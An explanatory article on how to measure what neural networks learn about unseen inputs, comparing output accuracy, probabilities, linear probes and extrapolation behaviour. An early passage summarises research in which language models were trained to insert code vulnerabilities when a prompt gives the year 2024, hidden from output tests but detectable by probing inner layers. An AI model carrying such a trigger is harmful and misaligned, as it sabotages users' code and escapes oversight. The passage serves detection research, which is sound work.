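# How to measure what neural networks learn about unseen inputs: outputs, probabilities and internal representations

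## Unseen inputs and the places where a network can be read

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as photographs paired with their correct labels. Generalisation is how well the trained network does on inputs outside that collection. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the network's answers with the correct ones, but they can also look at the probabilities behind each answer or the activity of the network's inner layers. Each of these is a readout, meaning a quantity taken from the network together with a rule for scoring it. Different readouts of the same network can give very different results.

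Suppose a network trained to label daytime photographs "cat" or "dog" is tested on infrared photographs taken at night, half of them of cats and half of dogs. It answers "dog" every time, so it is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its probabilities do help distinguish the animals. A typical cat photograph gets a cat probability of 0.3, and a typical dog photograph gets 0.1. If we pick one photograph of each animal at random, the cat photograph has the higher cat probability 93% of the time. The network still always answers "dog" because none of these probabilities reaches 0.5. A small classifier attached to an inner layer labels 90% of the night photographs correctly.

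Someone who reports only the 50% will conclude that the network hasn't learned to tell cats from dogs at night, and someone who reports only the 90% will conclude the opposite. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the 90% means little unless we know how the small classifier was trained.

Claims about what AI systems can and can't do often rest on a choice, usually unstated, of where to read the network. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call output tests the default way of assessing deep learning systems and describe a case where such tests fall short. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test that uses only 2023 prompts finds nothing wrong.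 Using the models' inner layers, MacDiarmid and colleagues could tell the triggering prompts from the harmless ones almost perfectly.

### From input to answer

To say where a readout comes from, it helps to cut the network in two. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, write a network f as

f = g∘φ, that is, f(x) = g(φ(x)).

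The function φ is the part of the network up to a chosen inner layer. It maps the input x to the hidden state, the list of numbers (activations) that x produces at that layer. The function g is the rest of the network, and it maps the hidden state to an output. The network can be split after any inner layer, so "the hidden state" always means the hidden state at a particular layer. In a network of twenty layers, g has fifteen layers if the split comes after layer 5 and one if it comes after layer 19.

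In a classifier, g outputs one score per class, called a logit. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any fixed total. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. The network's answer is the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability.

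With two classes, only the difference between the logits matters. This difference is the margin, m = z_cat − z_dog. The cat probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the answer switches from "dog" to "cat" at m = 0. In the night photographs, a cat probability of 0.3 corresponds to a margin of about −0.85 and one of 0.1 to about −2.2. The two animals are well separated, but most of the margins lie about 1.5 below the switching point, a distance called the threshold offset. Adding 1.5 to every margin corrects most of the answers without changing the order of the photographs.

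A network that predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, usually outputs a single number. Researchers can then inspect only the output value and the hidden states, because there is no softmax to produce probabilities.

A language model is a classifier applied repeatedly. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a rule picks one (the most probable, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), and the model runs again with that token added to the text. Generating a paragraph can take hundreds of these choices, and each one changes the input to all the later ones. Small chances of error accumulate. If the correct answer is ten tokens long and each correct token has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, random drawing produces the whole answer only about 35% of the time. If the rule instead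 picks the most probable token, a correct one-token answer with probability 0.4 never appears when a wrong token has probability 0.5.

### Kinds of unseen input

"Unseen" covers several situations that differ a good deal in difficulty. The mildest is the held-out input, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept out of training. For example, researchers might split 10,000 daytime photographs at random, train a network on 9,000 and test it on the held-out 1,000. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of work on language processing, note that for decades this was the usual test. Scores on such tests rose very fast. On GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks, they went from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 in less than a year. Over the same period, many studies found models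 that had excellent held-out scores but failed when the test data differed from the training data in topic, genre or sentence length. When models are trained on much of the web, it can also be unclear whether the held-out inputs really stayed out of training. Barez and colleagues point to evidence that a single copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate the score.

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the test inputs and that of the training inputs. The infrared photographs are one example. Rohlfs (2022), in *Generalization in neural networks*, gives another, a picture of a lion on a city block, which people recognise at once and some popular image classifiers get wrong. The term alone gives little information about what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point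 about systems that learn by acting in an environment, where there may be changes in the starting situation, the observations, the rewards or the way the environment responds.

An unseen combination is an input whose parts all occurred in training, but never together. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) arranges combinations in a grid. For example, four colours and four shapes make sixteen combinations. The network is trained on eight of them, chosen so that every colour and every shape appears exactly twice, and tested on the other eight. It might be trained on red circles and blue squares, then have to name both the colour and the shape of a red square.

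Extrapolation means prediction outside the region that the training data cover. A network that learned to compute x² from values of x between −1 and 1 is extrapolating when the input is 3. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation error as the network's average loss over test inputs outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the set of inputs that could have turned up in training.

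It is easy to see where D ends with one input variable, but much harder with thousands. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) cites a line of work on the convex hull of the training data, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. In high dimensions most test points fall outside the hull, including ordinary held-out ones, so on that view nearly all generalisation is extrapolation. Xu and colleagues' definition avoids this result, because a held-out photograph still belongs to the support of the distribution even when it lies outside the hull of the sample. However, nobody can write down that support for real photographs. The word "extrapolation" is therefore safest for simple numerical inputs, whose range is clear.

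These categories overlap. An unseen combination had zero probability in training, so it lies outside D, and testing on it is also a distribution shift.

### Scores

Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is easy to understand but can be misleading. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) points out that 90% accuracy means nothing if 90% of the examples are negative, because a classifier that always answers "negative" does as well. Accuracy also uses only the model's final choice. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) object that this discards the information needed to judge a model's uncertainty. For example, a cat probability of 0.49 and one of 0.01 both count as "dog".

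The usual score for numerical predictions is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. An error of 10 adds a hundred times as much to the total as an error of 1, so a few very inaccurate predictions can dominate the result.

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, scores the network's probabilities. For each input it is −log p, where p is the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, so a confident mistake gets a high loss. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (Howard, Qi and Silva, 2026) gives an example with three classes and probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. If the first class is correct, the loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.105 (with natural logarithms). If the third is correct, the loss is about 4.6.

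AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier correctly identifies against the share of negatives it wrongly flags as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Howard and colleagues warn that it doesn't show which threshold to use, and Flores and colleagues warn that it can make a model look more reliable than it is, because it doesn't measure whether the probabilities match real frequencies.

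These scores can differ widely on the same set of probabilities. For the night photographs, accuracy is 50% but AUC is 0.93. The log loss for typical photographs averages about 0.65, barely better than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Adding 1.5 to every margin would lower that log loss to about 0.41 and raise accuracy well above chance, but AUC would stay at 0.93.

### Linear probes

The small classifier in the invented case is a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that take a reading at many places in a network without disturbing it. To build one, a researcher freezes the network, runs labelled inputs through it and records the hidden state h that each produces at the chosen layer. The researcher then fits a classifier to those pairs of hidden states and labels. For a linear probe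 this classifier is

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b),

where training sets only the matrix W and the vector b, usually by minimising log loss. (To predict a number, leave out the softmax.) The probe's score comes from hidden states of inputs that played no part in fitting it. Alain and Bengio note that the fitting problem is convex, so there are no false optima for the procedure to get stuck in.

One experiment used probes at different depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. Probes near the input got 94% of validation images wrong. The error fell almost steadily with depth, reaching 31% at the last block. These figures describe one network on one set of images.

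When a probe performs the same task as the network, their accuracies can be compared directly. Ketha and Ramaswamy call the network's accuracy on test inputs "model generalisation" and a probe's accuracy on the hidden states for those inputs "latent generalisation". High latent generalisation shows that the information needed for the task can be decoded from the probed layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

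### Four questions for any readout

Most of the disagreements between readouts become easier to sort out once four things are known:

1. Where in the network is the quantity taken?
2. What decoder turns it into a verdict?
3. What data trained that decoder, and did they include the new distribution?
4. How is the result scored?

The choice of decoder matters because a decoder with enough capacity can memorise which label goes with each hidden state, as long as different inputs produce different states. Any network would then seem to handle new combinations. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) restricts its analysis to linear decoders for this reason.

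The decoder's training data are the easiest thing to overlook and probably matter most. The network's own answer also comes from a decoder, g, which was trained only on the original training set, whereas a probe may have been trained on additional data. In their 2025 experiments with colours, shapes and similar attributes, Uselis and colleagues trained networks on between a quarter and three quarters of the possible combinations. The networks' own answers on the remaining combinations were 60–80% correct, while linear probes on their features reached 100%. But those probes had been trained on examples of every combination, including the ones left out of the networks' training. Their accuracy shows that the features keep the attributes apart, but not that anyone could have found the right boundary without labels for the new combinations.

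Ketha and Ramaswamy's design closes that gap. They trained networks on data with some labels replaced at random and built their probes from the same corrupted data. In most of these networks, the probe on at least one layer was still more accurate than the network itself on correctly labelled test inputs. Because the probe had no information that the network's training had lacked, the result supports a stronger claim about what the hidden states contain.

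Using different metrics can also make a probe of the inner layers look better than the network's output. If a paper reports an AUC of 0.9 for a probe and an accuracy of 50% for the network's answers, the gap may come entirely from the choice of metrics, because the network's output probabilities might also have an AUC of 0.9.

If the probe in the cats and dogs example was trained only on daytime photographs, its 90% accuracy means that a boundary learned by day still works at night, and that the later layers lose information that was available earlier. If it was trained on labelled night photographs, the 90% means only that someone who already has night labels can use the hidden states to tell the two animals apart. The fair comparison is then with the network's own probabilities, using the same night labels to pick a better cutoff than 0.5. This shows how much of the gap between 50% and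 90% remains.

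## What each readout can show in principle

When a network chooses between two answers, its final hidden state h determines the margin m, and the margin determines the answer A:

h → m → A.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, work this out for a language model that has to reply "yes" or "no". The margin is u·h, a weighted sum of the activations in h. The weights u are the difference between the last layer's weights for "yes" and its weights for "no". (A model that writes freely can also produce neither word, and then this description no longer fits.)

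### The data-processing argument

If a rule predicts the truth, Y, from the network's answer, we can make the same predictions from the margin by working out the answer and then applying the rule. The best rule for the margin is therefore at least as good as the best rule for the answer. By the same reasoning, the best rule for the hidden state is at least as good as the best rule for the margin.

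Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. They usually state it in terms of mutual information, I, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

I(h; Y) ≥ I(m; Y) ≥ I(A; Y).

Villuri and colleagues use a more general version, which the statistician David Blackwell published in 1953. It covers every proper loss, meaning any score, such as log loss, on which a forecaster does best by giving honest probabilities.

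The night photographs are half cats and half dogs, so one bit of information is enough to identify the animal. The network answers "dog" every time, so its answers provide none of that information. The margins provide some, and the hidden state provides at least as much as the margins. In theory, the best possible probe must therefore beat the network's answers, so it is unsurprising when a probe does. Experiments can show how large the gap is and at which step it appears.

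The hidden state is itself computed from the input x, so the same argument gives I(x; Y) ≥ I(h; Y). The pixels of a photograph hold at least as much information about the animal it shows as any layer of any network that processes them.

If no two sentences produce the same hidden states in a language model, the hidden states identify the sentence and so contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved this for BERT, a language model from 2018, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved that the corresponding condition holds for text-generating models of the standard design. With probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different hidden states at the last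 token. The researchers found no exception in billions of comparisons across six models, and they also built an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt word for word from the hidden states of one layer.

The theorem applies before training as well as after it. If a prompt contains a logical argument, the hidden states of a model with random weights identify the prompt, and the prompt determines whether the argument is valid. In Shannon's sense, the hidden states therefore contain the information about validity, even though the model hasn't learned anything.

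Image networks do discard information. Many use ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct a convolutional layer's input from its output in nine networks trained on ImageNet. Among layers whose filters cover more than one pixel, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer of seven of the networks, but only 10–40% at the last. These figures are lower bounds, because larger decoders recovered more. Yet Alain and Bengio's probes for the image's label became more accurate with depth. Mutual information with the label can't explain that improvement, because it can't increase from one layer to the next.

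### Usable information

Mutual information doesn't account for limits on the decoder. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of intercepted messages in code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans because an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decipher them, but they are close to useless to a real eavesdropper without the key.

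The paper's remedy is to fix a set V of permitted decoders and to count only what those decoders can extract. A decoder here is a function that turns an input into probabilities for the possible values of Y. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average log loss that any decoder in V can reach when it sees X, and let H_V(Y) be the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The V-information from X to Y is the difference:

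I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

V-information is never negative, because its definition requires that decoders in V be able to ignore X. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, an ordinary probing experiment estimates it. For equal numbers of cats and dogs, the log loss without any input is 0.693 nats. If a probe lowers the loss to 0.25, the estimated V-information is 0.443 nats, or about 0.64 of the one bit available.

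A small calculation shows how V-information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the correct label is "same" if they are equal and "different" otherwise. A weight on either number moves a linear decoder's score toward the correct label in half the cases and away from it by the same amount in the other half. The decoder therefore can do no better than assign each label a probability of 50%, which means it gets zero usable information from x₁ and x₂.

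Now add a layer with two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂).

(h₁, h₂) is either (2, 0) or (0, 2) if the inputs are the same, and (0, 0) if they differ. A linear decoder only has to check whether h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1, so the usable information is now the full one bit. But the layer maps both (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) to (0, 0), which reduces the information about the input from two bits to one and a half. As in the image networks, the layer discards detail and puts what remains into a form that a simple decoder can use.

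Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Conditional probing*. If every sentence has its own serial number, that number has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's hidden states do, but the hidden states are far more useful. Limited data has a similar effect to limited computing power. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the data-processing inequality also fails when information is defined as what an observer can learn from a finite set of examples.

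Researchers disagree about how strong the decoder should be. Pimentel and colleagues argue for the strongest one available, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This is correct if the goal is to measure mutual information. However, they also prove that this quantity is a property of the sentences and not of BERT, and they end by recommending that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of decoder family, V, as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. This seems the better approach for judging what a network has learned, but it makes every result relative to the decoder. The claim "layer 12 contains the label" is therefore incomplete unless it names the decoder, as in "a linear probe can read the label from layer 12".

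At the final hidden layer, the best linear probe can't do worse than the network's own margin, u·h, because the margin is a linear function of that layer and so is itself a possible linear probe. This isn't guaranteed at earlier layers, because the steps between them and the answer are not linear.

### Ranking and threshold

Converting a margin into an answer can lose information. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements, describes this step with two quantities, sensitivity (written d′) and the criterion, which is the point at which the judge switches from one answer to the other (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026).

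Suppose that the margins for true statements and for false statements each follow a normal distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same standard deviation σ. Then

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ.

Pick one true and one false statement at random. The difference between their margins is also normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2·σ. It is positive with probability

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The position of the threshold doesn't appear in this formula.

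It does matter for accuracy. Suppose that the point halfway between the two means lies k standard deviations above the switching point, so that the network leans towards "yes". It then answers correctly on a share Φ(k + d′/2) of the true statements and Φ(d′/2 − k) of the false ones. If there are equally many of each,

accuracy = ½[Φ(k + d′/2) + Φ(d′/2 − k)].

An AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.71. The accuracy then depends on k as follows:

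| Offset k | AUC | True statements right | False statements right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.887 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.887 | 97% | 44% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.887 | 99.8% | 13% | 56% |
| 6 | 0.887 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The last row is close to a real case. Villuri and colleagues tested a small language model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 of their questions, although its margins had an AUC of 0.887. They report an offset of 4.6 standard deviations of all the margins pooled together, which is about 6 within-class standard deviations. Fitting one threshold raised accuracy to 81%, close to the 80% in the first row.

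The formulas assume that margins are normally distributed with equal spread, and real margins may meet neither condition. AUC itself doesn't depend on these assumptions. The accuracy formula also assumes equal numbers of true and false cases, and accuracy is harder to interpret when one class is rare.

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, gave a language model the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each patient would die within 90 days. About 16% did. With one wording of the question, the model predicted death for 69% of patients, with an accuracy of 46.9% and an AUC of 0.828. A second wording raised accuracy to 75.1% and AUC to 0.858. When the researchers added five similar patients and their outcomes to the prompt, accuracy rose again, to 82.8%, but AUC fell to 0.818. The model had become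 worse at telling which patients were at risk, and its accuracy rose because it now predicted death for only 18% of patients. Accuracy alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the examples improved the model's judgement.

A threshold fitted to the scores from the second wording, with no examples in the prompt, did even better, with 86.5% accuracy. But predicting survival for everyone gives 83.6%. The fitted thresholds predicted death for only 9% of patients, and the average of the accuracies on the two classes fell from 0.75 to 0.65. So a threshold that maximises accuracy may not suit a hospital that wants to find the patients who are likely to die.

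### Diagnosing an uninformative answer

If the answers are no better than chance, the AUCs of the margin and of a probe can help locate the problem. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases. A hidden state with only two activations illustrates how they differ. The activations are uncorrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. On average, true and false statements differ by 3 in the first activation and not at all in the second. A probe that reads the first activation has a d′ of 3 and an AUC of 0.98.

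In *miscalibration*, the network's weights u also point along the first activation, so the margin ranks the statements as well as the probe does. The answers are useless only because nearly all the margins lie on the same side of the switching point. Subtracting the same number from every margin should fix this, as should anything else that moves the margins back towards the switching point, such as putting a few worked examples in the prompt. These fixes don't require access to the hidden states.

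In *misalignment*, which the paper also calls concealment, u points along the second activation. The probe still has an AUC of 0.98, but the margin has an AUC of 0.5, and no adjustment to the output probabilities can help. Fixing this requires using the hidden state, for example by training a new final layer. In an intermediate case, where u lies at 60 degrees to the first activation, the margin has a d′ of 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 and an AUC of 0.86. The network then loses some of the information because of the direction of u and may lose more because of the threshold.

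*Absence* means the true and false statements don't differ in either activation. The probe and the margin are both near 0.5, and neither a new threshold nor a new readout should help.

Villuri and colleagues define absence by what linear probes can detect, so a null result doesn't rule out that a stronger decoder, or further computation by the network itself, would succeed. In the example with x₁ and x₂, a linear probe on the input finds nothing, yet two more units are enough to produce a perfect answer. If a probe does well at a middle layer but the margin is at chance, the cause may be misalignment, with u pointing the wrong way, or the later layers may have lost the information before it reached u. A probe on the final hidden state can distinguish these cases. Replacing the final layer can fix only the misalignment.

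Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes a case that the three diagnoses leave out, in which the margin ranks the classes in reverse and the AUC falls well below 0.5. A shift in the threshold can't cause this, because it moves every margin by the same amount. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Linear probes separated the two groups well, but the models often gave human texts the higher scores for "AI". In the two-activation picture, u points in the opposite direction to the class difference, which makes d′ −3 and the AUC 0.02. Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal when they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters. One model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, and fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%. Reversing the sign of the margin would raise the AUC to 0.97, but it takes some labelled examples to discover that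 the sign is wrong.

### Why a real probe can score below the output

The data-processing argument compares the best possible decoders, which researchers never have, so a probe can do worse than the network's own output without contradicting the theory.

When a probe scores below the model's own answer, the most common reason is that it had too few training examples. A linear probe on a large language model has thousands of weights to fit. Zhan and colleagues fitted probes to their model's final hidden state, where the best linear probe can't do worse than the answer. They confirmed that the answer was almost exactly a linear function of this state (correlation 0.988). On the patients used for this test, the answer had an AUC of 0.846. A probe trained on 100 patient records reached 0.836, and one trained on 250 reached 0.840. The probe matched the answer at about 500 records and reached 0.860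 with 4,470. A researcher with only 250 labelled patients would have wrongly concluded that the hidden state was less informative than the answer.

Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared BERT's hidden states with fastText vectors, which represent each word without its context. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech. Yet the researchers estimated an advantage for BERT in only five of eleven languages, and for Turkish their estimate put it 4.2% behind. They attribute this to the finite training sets. Xu and colleagues' theory of usable information includes a bound on such errors, which typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples and is larger for richer sets of decoders. A very flexible probe may therefore overfit, while a very simple one may be unable to express the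 relationship.

Probe results also depend on the layer. In Villuri and colleagues' small model, probes on the first few layers had an AUC of at most 0.60, compared with about 0.95 from layer 16 onwards. But Hewitt and colleagues found that linear probes recovered less about parts of speech from the later layers of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. Most of the decline was in information already available from the word itself. When they gave the probe the word's input vector alongside the hidden state, the rest of the part-of-speech information remained usable much deeper into the network.

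In a language model, a probe can also read the wrong position within a layer. The model computes a separate hidden state for every token, and as Nikolaou and colleagues note, the final state at the last token depends on the states of *all* the tokens at any earlier layer. Suppose a prompt contains a text followed by a question about it. Halfway through the network, much of the relevant information may still be at the positions of the text or the question, as Laubrock explains. A probe that reads only the last token at that layer will miss this information, even though the model will use it a few layers later to produce the output. The inequality applies to the whole layer and gives no guarantee for one position within it.

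A decoder is "best possible" only for the inputs on which it is tested. V-information has the same restriction, since H_V(Y | X) is the lowest loss on one particular distribution. For example, a probe trained on daytime photographs may rely on colour. Infrared photographs taken at night lack colour, so the probe may rank the animals in them less accurately than the network's own margin does.

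## Predictions on inputs far from the training data

The most direct test of what a network has learned is to give it an unfamiliar input and record the output. A simple version uses an invented language of two-letter words. If AA and GG are acceptable but AG and GE are not, most people would probably accept YY and reject YZ, even if they had never seen Y or Z used in the language.

### Identity rules and unseen letters

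Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, trained networks on this rule. The training set contained the 24 words from AA to XX, each rated 1, and 48 random mismatched words made from the same letters, each rated 0. They coded each letter as a one-hot vector, a list of 26 bits with a single 1. Averaged over 40 training runs, a network with one hidden layer gave AA a score near 1, YY and ZZ about 0.3, and mismatched words containing Y or Z between 0.3 and 0.5. Adding a second and third hidden layer made no difference.

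Tupper and Shahriari also proved that a large class of learners must fail in this way. Write L(D, w) for the score that a learner gives to the word w after training on the data D. Let σ be the operation that changes a final Y to Z and a final Z to Y, and leaves all other words alone. The argument has three steps:

1. No training word ends in Y or Z, so σ(D) = D.
2. Suppose the learner is indifferent to the swap, so that making it in both the training data and the test word leaves the score unchanged: L(σ(D), σ(w)) = L(D, w).
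3. Then L(D, YY) = L(σ(D), σ(YY)) = L(D, YZ).

An ordinary network with one-hot codes meets the condition in step 2. The input units for a final Y and a final Z are always 0 during training, and their weights start from the same random distribution, so the procedure doesn't favour either letter. A longer paper on the same problem, *Invariance, encodings, and generalization* (2021), extends the proof to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, and to any code in which the letters are perpendicular vectors of equal length. It also covers recurrent networks, which process the letters one at a time with the same weights, so sharing weights between the two positions is not enough to learn the rule.

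The choice of code matters. When the 2021 experiments gave each letter a random code with exactly three 1s, feedforward networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY. This is probably because Y's three bits also occur in the codes of familiar letters, so training has already adjusted their weights. Tupper and Shahriari had also tried random codes, but without restricting the number of 1s, and their networks scored matched and mismatched words equally high. The two experiments also used different activation functions and training procedures, so the codes may not explain the whole difference.

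The same failure can produce different scores. With one-hot codes, the 2021 feedforward networks rated unseen words at around 0.5, while the recurrent networks rated them nearer to 0. A network that rates all four new words at 0.1 correctly rejects YZ and ZY but also rejects YY and ZZ, which it should accept, so its accuracy is 50%. Someone who tested it only on words with mismatched letters would wrongly conclude that it had learned the rule.

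The proof applies to averages over many training runs. In a single network, the weights for Y and Z are different random numbers, so YY and YZ generally produce different hidden states. A probe trained on labelled examples of both words could tell them apart, but the probe would have learned the distinction from the new labels.

The psychologist Gary Marcus introduced an older test in 1998, in which a network must copy binary numbers. *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (2021) explains that standard networks fail on odd numbers if no number in the training data ended in 1. People naturally copy every digit in the same way, but a standard feedforward network is not biased towards doing so. The paper addresses this by changing the architecture to exploit the structure of the task.

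### Straight lines beyond the data

Unlike a letter, which either appears in the training data or doesn't, a numerical input can lie at any distance from that data. In a ReLU network with one input x and one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes max(0, wx + b). The graph of this function is flat on one side of a kink and slopes in a straight line on the other. The network's output is a weighted sum of these functions, so its graph consists of straight pieces joined at the kinks. Beyond the last kink, it continues as a straight line forever.

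Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to x² on the range from −3 to 3. Inside that range, many short pieces can follow the curve closely. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a well-fitted ReLU network continues to the right along roughly the line 6x − 9. The error is then

x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)².

At x = 4 the network predicts 15 instead of 16, which is still quite good, but at x = 6 it predicts 27 instead of 36, and at x = 100 it predicts 591 instead of 10,000.

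A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, so it must eventually become linear along any direction from the origin. In their paper on extrapolation, Xu and colleagues proved that the outputs of ReLU networks trained by gradient descent converge to a linear function along any such direction. In their experiments, straight lines fitted to the outputs beyond the training range had an R² above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, but they could extrapolate linear targets if the training data covered enough directions.

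Other activation functions lead to other errors. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, and the output of Rocha and colleagues' sigmoid network flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models, is nearly flat on one side and nearly linear on the other. The output of their GELU network grew in both directions because some of its units were nearly linear for large positive x and others for large negative x. It returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the correct value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, however, it followed the parabola more closely than the other two networks did, so the ranking of the three depends on the range of x tested.

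Rocha and colleagues also tested the absolute value function |x|, which ReLU networks can represent exactly. A network trained on both sides of the corner at zero extrapolated with almost no error. They take this as evidence that a network generalises outside its training data only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that produced the data. The experiment does show that extrapolation can succeed and that the form of the target matters. But a ReLU network's error on x² is also small just outside the training range, so a practical test needs to specify how much error is acceptable and at what distance from that range.

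The training data may not determine which predictions are correct outside its range. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compared the sine function with a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two never differ by more than about 0.007 between −π and π, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 800. A network made nearly the same predictions from π to 3π whichever function it was trained on, and these were wrong for both. Its average error on the sine was 156% of the function's average size, compared with 100% for always predicting 0.

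When Aguilar and colleagues replaced the input x with the pair (sin x, cos x), the error outside the training range fell to 0.3%, and the error inside it stayed at 0.3%. This confirms that accuracy within the training range can't predict accuracy beyond it. The result is weak evidence that the network discovered anything, though, because one of the two new inputs is already the correct output.

Architecture can also limit the output. Layer normalisation rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, a single such layer bounds the expected output, however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. In small experiments with sine, linear and quadratic targets, ordinary ReLU networks continued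 the trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalisation soon levelled off. Levelling off is wrong for the linear target, so a bounded prediction can still be incorrect.

### Reversion to a constant

Networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often behave in another way. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, the outputs tend to approach a single value. This value is often close to the best prediction a network could make without seeing the input, which they call the optimal constant solution (OCS). For N training examples with labels yᵢ and a loss function ℓ, it is

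f\* = argmin over f of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f, yᵢ).

The value of f\* depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, f\* assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training labels, so a training set with 60% cats, 30% dogs and 10% rabbits gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For mean squared error, f\* is the average label. Gaussian negative log-likelihood is used for networks that predict both a value and its uncertainty. For these, f\* is the mean and standard deviation of the training labels.

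Kang and colleagues trained convolutional networks on seven image datasets and a transformer on one text dataset, then tested them on shifted versions:

| Training data | Shifted test data | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photographs in ten classes | Synthetic corruptions | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches | Cross-entropy, squared error |
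| OfficeHome, product pictures | Photographs, clip art and art | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| BREEDS living-17 and non-living-26 (two datasets) | New subclasses of the same classes | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | Cross-entropy, squared error |
| SkinLesionPixels, images of skin | Patients from other countries | Gaussian |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with age | Blurred faces | Gaussian |

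To measure the size of each shift, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, using features from a separate pretrained network. The OOD (out-of-distribution) score is the average probability the classifier gives test inputs of being test inputs. A score of 0.5 means it can't tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the main network's outputs were from the OCS, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between probability distributions) for two of the losses and squared distance for the third.

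Across the datasets and all three losses, higher out-of-distribution (OOD) scores went with outputs closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS). The Gaussian networks' predicted uncertainty grew as the shift increased, which helps to rule out that outputs simply shrink towards zero.

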